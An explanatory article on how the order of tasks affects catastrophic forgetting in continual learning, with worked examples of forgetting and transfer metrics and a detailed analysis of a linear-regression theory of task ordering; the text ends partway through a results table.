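# Choosing the order of tasks to reduce forgetting in continual learning

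## Task order and how forgetting is measured

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Neural networks tend to forget earlier tasks, often quickly, when they train on new ones, and researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Humans and other animals are far better at continual learning (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022, *Three types of incremental learning*).

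Starting from a large pretrained model reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of robot-control models, cites work on language models that found this. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the premise that language models often forget earlier tasks when fine-tuned (trained further) on one task after another.

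How much a network forgets depends partly on the order of the tasks. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) gives a small example in which networks learn to tell cats from ships, frogs from trucks, and horses from deer in images. Over ten random starts, networks that learned horse/deer, then frog/truck, then cat/ship ended with a higher average accuracy on the three tasks than networks that learned them in the reverse order. The same tasks are neighbours in both orders, so the difference has to come from which tasks were early and which were late.

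### The table of errors

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced a way of recording results that much later work follows. After each task, the experimenter tests the model on every task, including those still to come, and enters the results in a table with one row per stage of training and one column per task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recorded accuracies, but theoretical work mostly uses errors. In the invented example below, a network learns tasks A, B and C in that order, and each cell gives the percentage of test images it misclassifies.

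| Stage | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After A | 6 | 40 | 52 |
| After B | 18 | 8 | 46 |
| After C | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| Same network, trained on that task alone | 6 | 12 | 9 |

The just-learned error is the error on a task immediately after training on it. Here the three values are 6, 8 and 10, with a mean of 8. This error is also called "current-task error", and *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses "learning accuracy" for the equivalent measure with accuracies. The final error is the average error over all tasks after training on the last one, which here is (30 + 14 + 10) / 3 = 18.

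Forgetting is the rise in between. Task A went from 6 to 30 and task B from 8 to 14, so average forgetting is (24 + 6) / 2 = 15 points. Task C does not count, since nothing came after it. For T tasks the three quantities obey a simple identity:

final error = mean just-learned error + ((T − 1) / T) × forgetting

In the table, that is 8 + (2/3) × 15 = 18. Two orders can therefore give the same final error but quite different amounts of forgetting, if the model that forgets less also learned the tasks less well at first.

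Backward transfer is the change that later training causes in performance on earlier tasks. Accuracy fell from 94 to 70 on A and from 92 to 86 on B, so backward transfer is −15, the average of the two changes. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on earlier tasks. Under this convention, which is Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, backward transfer is the negative of forgetting.

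Not every paper follows this convention, so readers have to check the sign before comparing results. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of predicting where road users will go, computes backward transfer from errors, so a positive value means that performance got worse. It also averages over every stage of training, not just the last. For the table above, its formula gives +13.5, the mean of 12 after task B and 15 after task C. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which is performance just after learning a task minus final performance, so lower is better.

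Papers also differ in which earlier accuracy they compare against. Forgetting is usually measured as the drop from a task's accuracy right after training on it. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) instead measures the drop from the best accuracy the model ever had on the task. In the paper's example, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each successive task. The usual definition gives a loss of 0.2, while the paper's gives 0.3 because training on the second task briefly improved accuracy on the first.

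Forward transfer is how much earlier tasks help or hinder the learning of a new one, and researchers measure it in two ways. The first compares the model's result on a task just after learning it with the result of training on that task alone. In the table, the gain is 0 for A, 4 points for B and −1 for C, an average of +1. The survey *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) uses this version. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead compare the model with an untrained one on each task just before the model trains on it. This gives 10 points for B and 4 for C, an average of +7. The first version suits questions about task order better because it measures how well the model learns the task.

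*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) also compares continual learning with learning from scratch. Its formula is the continual-learning error minus the from-scratch error, so a negative value indicates a benefit, although the paper's text describes a positive value as the benefit.

All of these numbers can be computed only after the data has been divided into tasks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, tested how much the division matters. They moved the weights of a small "teacher" network along a fixed path and trained a "student" network to imitate the teacher as it changed. When they cut the same path into more, shorter tasks and kept the total computation the same, the student retained different parts of the path.

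### What the model knows about the task

A forgetting score also depends on what the model must infer at test time, and van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings. In task-incremental learning, it is always clear which task the model must perform. In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same but the circumstances change, as with driving in different weather, and the model is not told which circumstances apply. In class-incremental learning, the model must distinguish between all the classes it has learned so far. For example, if it learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, it must also distinguish a cat from a cow.

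Task-incremental learning is the easiest setting, since a separate network for each task would forget nothing. Li and Hiratani describe their image experiments as task-incremental, but their networks share the same output units across tasks, so a unit that stands for "cat" in one task stands for "frog" or "truck" in another. Under the definitions of van de Ven and colleagues, this looks closer to domain-incremental learning, and it allows training on one task to do more damage to performance on another.

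### Why new training disturbs old weights

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than a task has training examples. Many different settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and the one training reaches depends on the starting weights.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, gradient descent run until the error is zero stops exactly at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. Lin and colleagues build their theory on this fact, as do Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs of the new task, y is the vector of its targets, and w′ is the vector of weights left by the previous task, the new weights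 are the w that minimises ‖w − w′‖ among all w with Xw = y.

A linear model with two weights can show forgetting. Let task 1 be a single example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The weights that fit it are those that add up to 2, which form a straight line. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input, so training from (0, 0) moves the weights in the direction (1, 1). That direction is perpendicular to the line, so training stops at (1, 1), the point on the line closest to the start. Let task 2 have inputs (1, 0) and target 2, so that the first weight must equal 2. Training on it moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The model now predicts 3 on task 1 instead of 2, and its squared error on that task has risen from 0 to 1.

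In the reverse order, training on task 2 moves the weights from (0, 0) to (2, 0). Those weights also fit task 1, so training on task 1 next doesn't change them, and the model forgets nothing.

The two tasks in this example are jointly solvable because one setting of the weights, (2, 0), fits both perfectly. Evron and colleagues assume joint solvability throughout, as do Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*. Both groups also measure forgetting on the training data. A just-learned task then has zero error, so forgetting cannot be negative, and in a single-pass order (each task learned exactly once) forgetting and final error are equivalent. Lin and colleagues let each task have its own correct weights, add noise, and measure error on fresh data. In their setting, forgetting and final error can differ, and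 forgetting can be negative.

When a linear model has more training examples than weights, each task has a single best fit, and training reaches it from any starting weights. Lin and colleagues show that expected forgetting then depends only on how far the last task's correct weights are from those of the other tasks, so the order of the earlier tasks does not matter. That order can matter in overparameterised linear models, because their weights after training on a task still depend on the weights they started with.

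Deep networks are not linear, so the nearest-fit result does not hold exactly for them. But very wide networks behave almost linearly in their weights during training, which is the usual argument for studying the linear case.

### Who sets the order

P tasks, each learned once, have P! possible orders: 6 for three tasks, 24 for four, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Li and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four road-layout tasks, which took 288 training runs with four algorithms and three repetitions. Trying every order is infeasible beyond a handful of tasks, so a useful method has to choose an order using information that takes less computation to obtain. Li and Hiratani's method, for instance, trains only P networks, one per task, to estimate how similar the tasks are.

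Often nobody can choose the task order. Korte and colleagues note that it can come from the environment, the learner's own behaviour, or the experimenter. For example, a forecasting model in a self-driving car encounters motorway ramps and roundabouts in whatever order the fleet expands to them. In strictly online learning, where nobody controls the order in which data arrive, a theory of task order can at most predict how hard a given stream will be.

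Other cases leave some freedom:

- Robots need time and effort to switch between tasks, so they tend to learn in blocks, and engineers can decide which block comes first. Evron and colleagues describe a similar case, a car that learns to detect pedestrians in one country until it does so well and then travels by ship to the next.
- Developers who fine-tune a language model in stages can decide the sequence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions, in all six orders. Both models ended up complying with harmful requests more often than before, by an amount that varied with the order, and much of the variation followed the final task.
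- A system that can postpone a task may wait until the model is in a better state to learn it.

Planning an order requires samples from every task in advance, and with those samples one could in principle mix the data and train on all the tasks at once. Li and Hiratani argue that joint training can still be impractical or too expensive. They give the example of language models, whose training text is so large that several passes over it are not feasible.

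### The proposal

Lin and colleagues recommend that anyone who can choose the task order should "diversify the tasks in the early stage and learn more different ...". They derived this advice from a formula for expected forgetting in overparameterised linear models, then tried it on neural networks with small image tasks. They judge two tasks to be similar when the ideal weights for each are close, which is one of several possible measures. If the tasks fall into two equally large categories, the advice is to alternate between them, as in A, B, A, B.

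Lin and colleagues' intuition is that dissimilar early tasks make the model explore a wider range of features, which gives it more to build on when it learns later tasks. They add that the harm done by differences among the early tasks fades as more tasks follow. Their advice is for minimising forgetting, and they note that the order with the least forgetting does not always have the lowest final error.

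The three animal and vehicle tasks roughly illustrate the rule of placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. Cat/ship and frog/truck look similar because each separates an animal from a vehicle, while horse/deer separates two animals, so the rule would put horse/deer in the middle. Neither of the orders that Li and Hiratani compare does this, but the better one starts with two dissimilar tasks and the worse one with the two similar tasks.

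## A linear model in which alternating dissimilar tasks reduces forgetting

Lin and colleagues base their advice on an exact formula for expected forgetting, which they can derive because every task in their setting is a linear regression with random inputs.

One model with p weights is trained on T tasks, each with n training examples, where p is at least n + 2. Each example has p inputs and a target. The inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus random noise of variance σ². The weights in that sum are the task's ideal weights, written v(i) for the task in position i.

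The inputs follow the same distribution in every task, so tasks can differ only in their ideal weights. If two tasks differ, the same input has a different correct answer in each, so no single set of weights predicts both correctly on new data.

The model starts with all its weights at zero and learns the tasks in turn. It fits each task's examples exactly, noise included, with the smallest change to its weights. The error on task i is ‖w − v(i)‖², the squared distance between the current weights w and the task's ideal weights v(i). For inputs of this kind, this distance equals the mean squared error on fresh, noise-free examples. Let d(i, j) = ‖v(i) − v(j)‖² be the squared distance between the ideal weights of tasks i and j, which is small when the tasks are similar.

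### What learning one task does to the weights

The n examples of a task constrain the p weights in only n directions, and training changes the weights only along those directions. Because the inputs are random, the directions are random too, and on average they capture a share n/p of the squared length of any fixed vector. Lin and colleagues write r = 1 − n/p for the remaining share, which training does not change. With 50 examples, r is 0.5 for 100 weights and 0.95 for 1,000 weights.

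This gives a simple rule for how the expected error on task i changes when the model learns a new task:

new error on i = r × old error on i + (1 − r) × d(i, new task) + nσ²/(p − n − 1)

The last part comes from fitting the noise in the new examples. Suppose instead that there is no noise, r = 0.5, and the weights are exactly right for task A. The model then learns task B, whose ideal weights lie at squared distance D from those of A. Its error on A rises from 0 to 0.5D, and its error on B falls from D to 0.5D. Some error on B remains even though the model fits B's training examples perfectly, because on average half of the squared distance to B's ideal weights lies in directions that those examples do not constrain.

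When the rule is applied once per task, the error on task i after t tasks includes a contribution of (1 − r) × r^(t−k) × d(i, k) from every task k so far. This contribution, the trace of task k, is largest right after training on k, and each later task multiplies it by r.

### The formula for forgetting

By applying this rule to every task and subtracting the just-learned errors, Lin and colleagues obtain

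expected forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × the sum over i from 1 to T − 1 of [ size term + distance term + noise term ]

The three terms are as follows.

- The size term is (r^T − r^i) × ‖v(i)‖², and it comes from the starting weights. At zero, the model's error on task i is ‖v(i)‖², and each task multiplies what remains of that starting error by r. Less of it remains at the end than just after task i, so the size term is negative.
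- The noise term is pσ²/(p − n − 1) × (r^i − r^T). Fitted noise builds up as the model learns more tasks, so this term is positive. It depends only on positions, and reordering the tasks cannot change it.
- The distance term is the sum, over every later task j, of c(i, j) × d(i, j), where c(i, j) = (1 − r) × [r^(T−j) + r^(T−i) − r^(j−i)].

When they discuss task order, Lin and colleagues assume that all the ideal weight vectors have the same length. The size term is then the same for every order, so only the distance term matters. If the lengths differ, the size term on its own favours learning the tasks with the longest ideal weight vectors first. They also simulated the process with eight tasks of 50 examples each, and the averages of 300 runs were very close to the formula's curves.

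### Why early, adjacent pairs count least

The coefficient c(i, j) determines how much the distance between two tasks adds to forgetting, given their positions. Its three powers of r each correspond to one trace. For a pair in which i comes before j, and j is not the last task:

- r^(T−j) is the trace of task j in the final error on task i. It is the ordinary damage that later training does to an earlier task.
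- r^(T−i) is the trace of task i in the final error on task j.
- r^(j−i) is the trace of task i in the just-learned error on task j. Forgetting is final error minus just-learned error, so this one has a minus sign.

The minus sign allows dissimilarity to reduce forgetting. Suppose a model learns task A and then a very different task B. Right after training on B, the weights still carry much of A, which makes predictions on B worse. Later tasks overwrite part of what is left of A, which reduces this error on B. The reduction offsets some of the new error that the later tasks cause, so measured forgetting goes down.

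The effect is largest when A comes immediately before B, because A's trace is then at full strength, and when many tasks follow, because they wear the trace away further. The ordinary damage that B does to A also fades as more tasks follow. Moving a pair earlier without changing the gap between its tasks always lowers c(i, j), and so does moving the later task closer to the earlier one. Positions 1 and 2 therefore always have the smallest coefficient.

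With four tasks and r = 0.5, the coefficients are:

| Earlier position | Later position 2 | Later position 3 | Later position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| 2 | | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | | | 0.5 |

For example, the coefficient for positions 1 and 2 is 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125 − 0.5) = −0.0625. If the tasks in those positions became less similar and nothing else changed, expected forgetting would fall. The largest coefficient is 1 − r. Every pair that includes the last task has this coefficient, however early the other task comes, because no later task can weaken the last task's trace.

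With four tasks, c(1, 2) is negative only when r is below about 0.618, which means that a task has more than about 38 examples for every 100 weights. Lin and colleagues write that it is negative for four tasks without stating this condition. With ten tasks, the threshold for r rises to about 0.91. With two or three tasks, c(1, 2) is never negative.

Order can matter even without a negative coefficient, though. With three tasks, the distance part of the formula is proportional to r² × d(1, 2) + d(1, 3) + d(2, 3). Since r² is less than 1, the two most dissimilar tasks should come first, in either order. If similar-looking tasks have close ideal weights, the horse/deer task from the earlier example can come first or second but not last. The better of the two orders Li and Hiratani compared started with horse/deer, and the worse one ended with it. However, that comparison measured final accuracy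 in nonlinear networks, so it is only loosely related to the formula.

### Two categories of equal size

Suppose the tasks fall into two equally large categories, A and B. Tasks in the same category have identical ideal weights, and the squared distance between the categories is D. Four tasks then have only three distinct orders, since exchanging the labels A and B changes nothing. Only mixed pairs, with one task from each category, add to the distance term. For r = 0.5 the coefficients in the table above give:

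| Order | Positions of the mixed pairs | Sum of coefficients × D | Divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 1–2, 1–4, 2–3, 3–4 | 1.0625D | 0.354D |
| ABBA | 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 | 1.125D | 0.375D |
| AABB | 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 | 1.3125D | 0.438D |

The last column gives each order's average forgetting from the distance term. Alternating the categories (ABAB) lowers it by 19% compared with learning them in blocks (AABB), but by only about 6% compared with ABBA. Total forgetting also includes the size term, which is negative and the same for all three orders. If the two categories' ideal weights are perpendicular and there is no noise, total forgetting is 26% lower under ABAB than under AABB.

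ABAB is best for every r strictly between 0 and 1. Its sum is lower than that of AABB by 2r(1 − r)²D and lower than that of ABBA by r(1 − r)³D. Both differences are zero at r = 0 and r = 1. The advantage over AABB is largest at r = 1/3, where each task has two examples for every three weights.

When the two categories are equally large, every position belongs to exactly T/2 mixed pairs, whatever the order. The parts of the coefficients that depend on how early the tasks come, r^(T−i) and r^(T−j), therefore add up to the same total in every order. Only the total of r^(j−i), which depends on the gap between the two tasks, can change. Alternation is best because it packs the mixed pairs most closely together. In this case, the formula supports placing dissimilar tasks next to each other, but putting the variety early has no separate effect.

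Lin and colleagues prove that alternation minimises forgetting in three cases:

- four tasks in two categories;
- six tasks in two categories;
- six tasks in three categories that are all equally far apart, where the best order is ABCABC.

For six tasks, a computer enumeration of the distinct orders showed that every other order causes more forgetting than the alternating one. With two categories and r = 0.5, the sum of the distance terms is about 2.19D for AAABBB and 1.5D for ABABAB, which is 31% lower.

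With three categories, not placing similar tasks next to each other is not enough to minimize forgetting. The order ABCBCA meets this condition, yet it leads to more forgetting than ABCABC. In ABCBCA, the two B tasks are only two steps apart, as are the two C tasks, whereas ABCABC keeps every pair of similar tasks three steps apart.

Lin and colleagues expect alternation to be best for more tasks and more categories, as long as the categories are equally far apart, but they do not prove it. They call the general problem, in which every pair of tasks may have a different distance, highly nontrivial. The formula can still give the forgetting for any particular order. With 100 tasks in two categories and r = 0.9, average forgetting from the distance term is about 0.07D for strict alternation and about 0.42D for two blocks of 50. With only four tasks and the same r, alternation improves on blocks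 by just 5%. In a model with many spare weights, each task changes the weights only a little, so order has a large effect only over a long sequence.

### One odd task among many

The other special case has one odd task, and all the remaining tasks share the same ideal weights. The question is where to put the odd one. With four tasks and r = 0.5, the coefficients of the three pairs that include it add up to:

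| Position of the odd task | Sum of coefficients × D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625D |
| 2 | 0.5625D |
| 3 | 0.8125D |
| 4 | 1.5D |

Forgetting is lowest when the odd task comes second and by far the highest when it comes last. If it comes last, no later task weakens its effect, so its full effect remains in the error on the other three. Learning it first is slightly worse than learning it second. In second place, it follows a dissimilar task, so its error just after learning is already higher and rises less afterward.

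Lin and colleagues show that the best position always lies between 2 and T/2 and that it moves earlier as the model grows relative to the number of examples. For four tasks it is therefore always the second. Longer sequences leave more room. Apart from a constant, the sum for an odd task in position i is D × ([(1 − r)(T − 2) + r] × r^(T−i) + r^i), which for ten tasks gives:

| Examples per 100 weights | r | Best position of the odd task out of ten |
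|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2 |

(The proof in the paper ends with a closed-form solution that has T − 1 in its denominator where the previous line implies T − 3. Anyone who wants to calculate a position from it should use T − 3.)

The expression in the table's formula has two parts that change in opposite directions as the odd task moves later. The part with r^(T−i) grows because fewer tasks remain to wear away the odd task's trace, and the part with r^i shrinks because more dissimilar tasks come before the odd task. When r is close to 1, each task wears away only a little of that trace, so the odd task needs more tasks after it. Lin and colleagues explain the shift differently. They argue that a large model has room for both kinds of task and that ending on a long run of the common kind helps the majority.

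This case supports the advice to vary the tasks early. The odd task falls in the first half of the sequence, and the second half is uniform. The odd task's best position is slightly different for final error, which is always lowest when that task comes first.

### Models without spare weights

The results above require more weights (p) than examples (n). If n is at least p + 2, the final weights keep no trace of earlier tasks. Lin and colleagues prove that expected forgetting is then exactly the average of d(i, T), the distance between each earlier task i and the last task T.

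In the example with two categories, the distance term is 2D/3 for ABAB, ABBA and AABB, because the last task always differs from two of the three before it. If only one of the four tasks is from a different category, the term is D when that task comes last and D/3 otherwise. The overparameterised formula gives the same distance term at r = 0, where c(i, j) equals 1 for pairs that include the last task and 0 for all others.

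At the opposite extreme, as the number of weights grows without limit, r approaches 1 and every coefficient approaches 0, so forgetting over a fixed number of tasks disappears whatever their order. The order of the earlier tasks therefore matters only between these extremes, when the model has spare weights but each task still changes a substantial share of what the model has learned.

### Does variety widen what the model has learned?

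Lin and colleagues' intuition for their advice is that varied early tasks widen the range of features, and that the harm from early differences fades.

The formula supports the fading. It appears directly in r^(T−i) and r^(T−j), which shrink as the number of later tasks grows.

The linear model does not support the idea that starting with varied tasks teaches features that make later tasks easier to learn. A linear model has a fixed set of inputs and cannot learn new features from them, and every task here draws its inputs from the same distribution, so a varied start gives the model no new kind of input. The error on the third task just after learning it also depends only on d(1, 3) and d(2, 3), not on d(1, 2). Making the first two tasks less similar, without changing their distances to the third, would therefore not make the third easier to learn.

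Alternating tasks lowers forgetting in this model because forgetting is measured as the final error minus the error just after each task is learned. For two equal categories, the final error is the same in every order, so ABAB shows less forgetting than AABB only because the model learns some tasks less well in the first place. Deep networks, unlike this model, learn features, and varied early tasks might help them in the way that Lin and colleagues describe. Showing this would require experiments on such networks or a theory that includes feature learning.

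### How much depends on the assumptions

Tsipory and colleagues call the assumption of identically distributed random inputs restrictive. They think it may be a poor starting point for studying orders based on similarity, because the earlier analysis by Evron and colleagues to some extent suggests that order has limited influence under such assumptions. They also object that giving each task its own ideal weights makes similarity depend on quantities that nobody can observe in practice. Their own work assumes jointly solvable tasks but allows the inputs to differ in any way. They still describe the conclusions of Lin and colleagues as broadly aligned with theirs.

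The formula applies only in some cases because, in this model, tasks can conflict only by requiring different answers to the same inputs. In many real sequences, the inputs also change, as when a network learns to recognise animals and then vehicles. Li and Hiratani built a linear model in which the inputs of different tasks can overlap to different degrees, partly to cover such cases.

Another assumption is that the model fits every task exactly. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, drop it and train the model with a single pass over each task's data. They also extend the analysis from linear regression to any convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. As a result, they obtain upper bounds on expected forgetting instead of exact values. As in the formula of Lin and colleagues, each bound multiplies the squared distance between two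 tasks by a coefficient that depends on their positions, but these coefficients are never negative, so greater dissimilarity cannot lower the bound.

For strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some minimum μ, the best order depends on q = 4(1 − γμ)^n, where γ is the size of the training steps and n is the number of examples per task. If q is below 1, which requires enough examples per task, the coefficient is (q + 2) × q^(T−j), which depends only on the position j of the later task, and the bound is lower when similar tasks are far apart. This only partly supports alternation. For four tasks in two categories, the distance part of the bound is (q + 2)(q² + q + 2)D for both ABAB and ABBA, and (q + 2)(2q + 2)D for AABB. AABB is worst, as in the formula of Lin and colleagues, but ABAB no longer beats ABBA. The two tie because Cao and colleagues drop the subtracted just-learned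 error from the bound when q is below 1, and that error is what separates the two orders in the exact formula.

If q is above 1, or if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the advice reverses and the bound is lower when similar tasks are close together. This alone is weak evidence against alternation. The factor of 4 in q comes from the inequalities in the proof, and the share of the old error that remains after a pass over the data, (1 − γμ)^n, is always below 1. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee less forgetting. Still, Cao and colleagues saw less forgetting in small neural networks when similar tasks were close together, so loose bounds don't fully explain the disagreement.

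## Forward transfer, and why less forgetting can leave the final model no better

An order can reduce forgetting either by improving the final model or by making the model learn the tasks less well to begin with. In the linear model of Lin and colleagues, alternating between two equal categories of task reduces forgetting only in the second way.

### Where the reduction comes from

For the last task, the just-learned error and the error at the end of training are the same. The sum that defines forgetting can therefore run over all T tasks, which gives

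(T − 1) × forgetting = T × final error − sum of the just-learned errors

This rearranges the earlier identity, which follows from the definitions alone and so holds for every model and every order. An order that lowers forgetting must lower the final error, raise the just-learned errors, or both.

An example with four tasks in two categories and r = 0.5 shows which of these happens in the linear model. Two tasks from different categories that are g steps apart add (1 − r) × r^g × D to the sum of the just-learned errors. That is 0.25D for neighbours, 0.125D for tasks two steps apart and 0.0625D for tasks three steps apart. The order ABAB has three mixed pairs of neighbours and one mixed pair three steps apart, which together add 0.8125D.

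| Order | 4 × final error | Sum of just-learned errors | 3 × forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 1.875D | 0.8125D | 1.0625D |
| ABBA | 1.875D | 0.75D | 1.125D |
| AABB | 1.875D | 0.5625D | 1.3125D |

These figures are calculated from the theorem of Lin and colleagues and do not appear in their paper. They cover only the distance terms, because the size and noise terms are the same for all three orders. ABAB has 0.25D less total forgetting than AABB, but its just-learned errors are higher by the same amount, so the final error does not change.

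Lin and colleagues note in an appendix that order does not affect the final error in this case, because every task has the same total distance to the others. They conclude that alternation is optimal for both forgetting and final error, which is correct, but AABB gives the same final error. The same reasoning covers three equal categories that are equally far apart. So order does not affect the final error in any case where they prove that alternation minimises forgetting.

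The effect is larger in long sequences. In the earlier example with 100 tasks and r = 0.9, alternation cut forgetting from about 0.42D to 0.07D, but the distance part of the final error was 0.5D either way. With alternation, the model forgot little because it never fit any task closely, and the mean just-learned error rose from about 0.09D to 0.43D.

The final model can even end up no better than an untrained one. Suppose the two categories' ideal weights are perpendicular and equally long, and there is no noise. The average final error then equals the error at zero weights, regardless of the order or number of tasks, because any gain on one category is offset by an equal loss on the other. Weights halfway between the two ideals would halve the error, but training on one task at a time does not converge to them.

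Order does affect how the error is split between the categories. In the four-task example, the final errors on A and B always add up to 0.9375D. AABB leaves 0.75D on A and 0.1875D on B, and ABAB leaves 0.625D and 0.3125D. ABBA gives the most even split, with 0.375D on A and 0.5625D on B. Someone who wants to avoid a large error on either category would choose ABBA, although ABAB has the lowest forgetting.

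Measured scores can mislead in the same way. In the motion-forecasting experiments of Li and colleagues, a poor first fit made backward transfer look good. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) proposes a relative measure, which compares how much performance the model loses on a task with how much it gained by training on it. In an invented example, accuracy on a task rises from 50% to 90% under one order, then falls to 60%. Under another order, it rises from 50% to 70%, then falls to 55%. The second order halves forgetting, from 30 points to 15, but both orders lose three quarters of what training gained, and the second leaves the model less accurate on the task.

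### The order with the lowest final error

The distance part of the final error is simpler than that of forgetting. Let S(i) be the total distance from the task in position i to all the others, that is, the sum of d(i, k) over every other task k. Then

distance part of final error = (1/T) × the sum over i of (1 − r) × r^(T−i) × S(i)

Each task's total distance to the others is multiplied by a factor that depends only on the task's position and grows toward the end of the sequence. The sum of these products is smallest when the largest total distances get the smallest factors, so Lin and colleagues recommend learning tasks in decreasing order of total distance, which puts the most dissimilar task first. They state the rule for ideal weights of equal length, but it also holds when the lengths differ, because the size term of the final error is the same in every order.

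Unlike the formula for forgetting, in which the gap between two tasks matters, this rule does not depend on which tasks are next to each other. Two tasks with the same total distance can swap places without changing the final error, even if the swap puts similar tasks side by side.

The two aims lead to different orders when one task is unlike all the rest. For four tasks and r = 0.5, the theorem gives:

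| Position of the odd task | 4 × final error | Sum of just-learned errors | 3 × forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0625D | 0.4375D | 0.625D |
| 2 | 1.1875D | 0.625D | 0.5625D |
| 3 | 1.4375D | 0.625D | 0.8125D |
| 4 | 1.9375D | 0.4375D | 1.5D |

Moving the odd task from first to second place puts a dissimilar task on each side of it. This raises the just-learned errors by 0.1875D in total but the final errors by only 0.125D, so forgetting falls. Choosing this order because it gives the least forgetting would make the distance part of the final error about 12% higher.

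Lin and colleagues explain the difference by noting that final error is an average over all tasks, so it is lowest when the final model suits most of them. Last place is by far the worst position for reducing either forgetting or final error.

The conflict is sharper with two categories of unequal size. With four A tasks and two B tasks, and again r = 0.5, each B task has a total distance of 4D and each A task has 2D, so the rule puts both B tasks first (BBAAAA). Of all 15 orders, however, ABABAA has the least forgetting.

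| Order | Final error | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| BBAAAA | 0.344D | 0.272D |
| ABABAA | 0.380D | 0.200D |

The order with the lowest final error keeps similar tasks together and has 36% more forgetting than ABABAA. In this model, then, the advice to vary the tasks and place dissimilar ones next to each other helps reduce forgetting but not final error. The advice to learn the unusual tasks early does help reduce final error.

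When there are more examples than weights, task order affects final error only through which task comes last, as it does for forgetting. Lin and colleagues' formula for the final error is then the sum of the last task's distances to the others, divided by the number of tasks T, plus a noise term. The best last task is again the one with the smallest total distance to the others.

### How earlier tasks help or hinder a new one

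The just-learned errors also determine forward transfer. Applying the rule for expected error up to the moment when the model has just learned task t gives

just-learned error on t = r^t × ‖v(t)‖² + the sum over earlier tasks i of (1 − r) × r^(t−i) × d(i, t) + pσ²/(p − n − 1) × (1 − r^t)

(The main text of the paper leaves out the factor 1 − r^t in the noise part, but the proof in the appendix includes it.)

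An earlier task i thus affects task t with weight (1 − r) × r^(t−i), called the trace of task i, so the most recent task counts most. With r = 0.5, the three tasks before t have weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, starting with the most recent. With r = 0.9, as in a model with many spare parameters, the weights are 0.09, 0.081 and 0.073, so recency matters much less. A smaller distance to any earlier task lowers the error, and a similar task immediately before the new one lowers it most.

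Whether an earlier task helps at all depends on the comparison with learning from scratch. If the from-scratch model also starts at zero weights, subtracting the continual learner's error from its error gives

gain on task t = the sum over earlier tasks i of (1 − r) × r^(t−i) × [‖v(t)‖² − d(i, t) − pσ²/(p − n − 1)]

An earlier task helps with a new one if the earlier task's ideal weights are closer to the new task's ideal weights than zero is, with some margin for noise. If all the ideal weight vectors have the same length and there is no noise, the angle between the two tasks' vectors must be less than 60 degrees. Perpendicular tasks therefore hinder each other, because after learning one, the model starts the next from a worse point than zero.

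ABAB therefore has the worst forward transfer of the three four-task orders, and AABB has the best. Since the final error is the same, alternation reduces forward transfer by as much as it reduces forgetting.

Cao and colleagues derive a similar expression for models that make a single pass over each task's data. It is an upper bound on the just-learned error, in which the squared distance to task i has the coefficient (q + 2) × q^(t−i). If q is below 1, recent tasks again have the largest coefficients. If q is above 1, older tasks do, although this may be because the bound is loose and not because of how the model behaves. The bound covers only the continual learner, not the model trained from scratch, so it cannot by itself show whether earlier tasks help.

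### Measurements on neural networks

In 2023 Lin and colleagues tested the prediction about recent tasks by modifying a method called TRGP (trust region gradient projection). For each layer of the network, TRGP selects the old tasks most correlated with the new one and reuses a rescaled part of the weights associated with them. TRGP treats the selected tasks equally, while the modified version, TRGP+, gives a larger weight to the more recent ones. In the experiments, TRGP+ selected two old tasks per layer and gave the more recent one a weight of 1.2 and the other 0.8.

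They used two standard benchmarks with ten tasks each. In permuted MNIST, each task uses handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. The last column below is calculated from the identity, which for accuracies is: mean just-learned accuracy = final accuracy − (9/10) × backward transfer.

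| Benchmark | Method | Final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer (points) | Mean just-learned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | TRGP | 96.34 | −0.80 | 97.1 |
| Permuted MNIST | TRGP+ | 96.75 | −0.46 | 97.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | TRGP | 74.46 | −0.90 | 75.3 |
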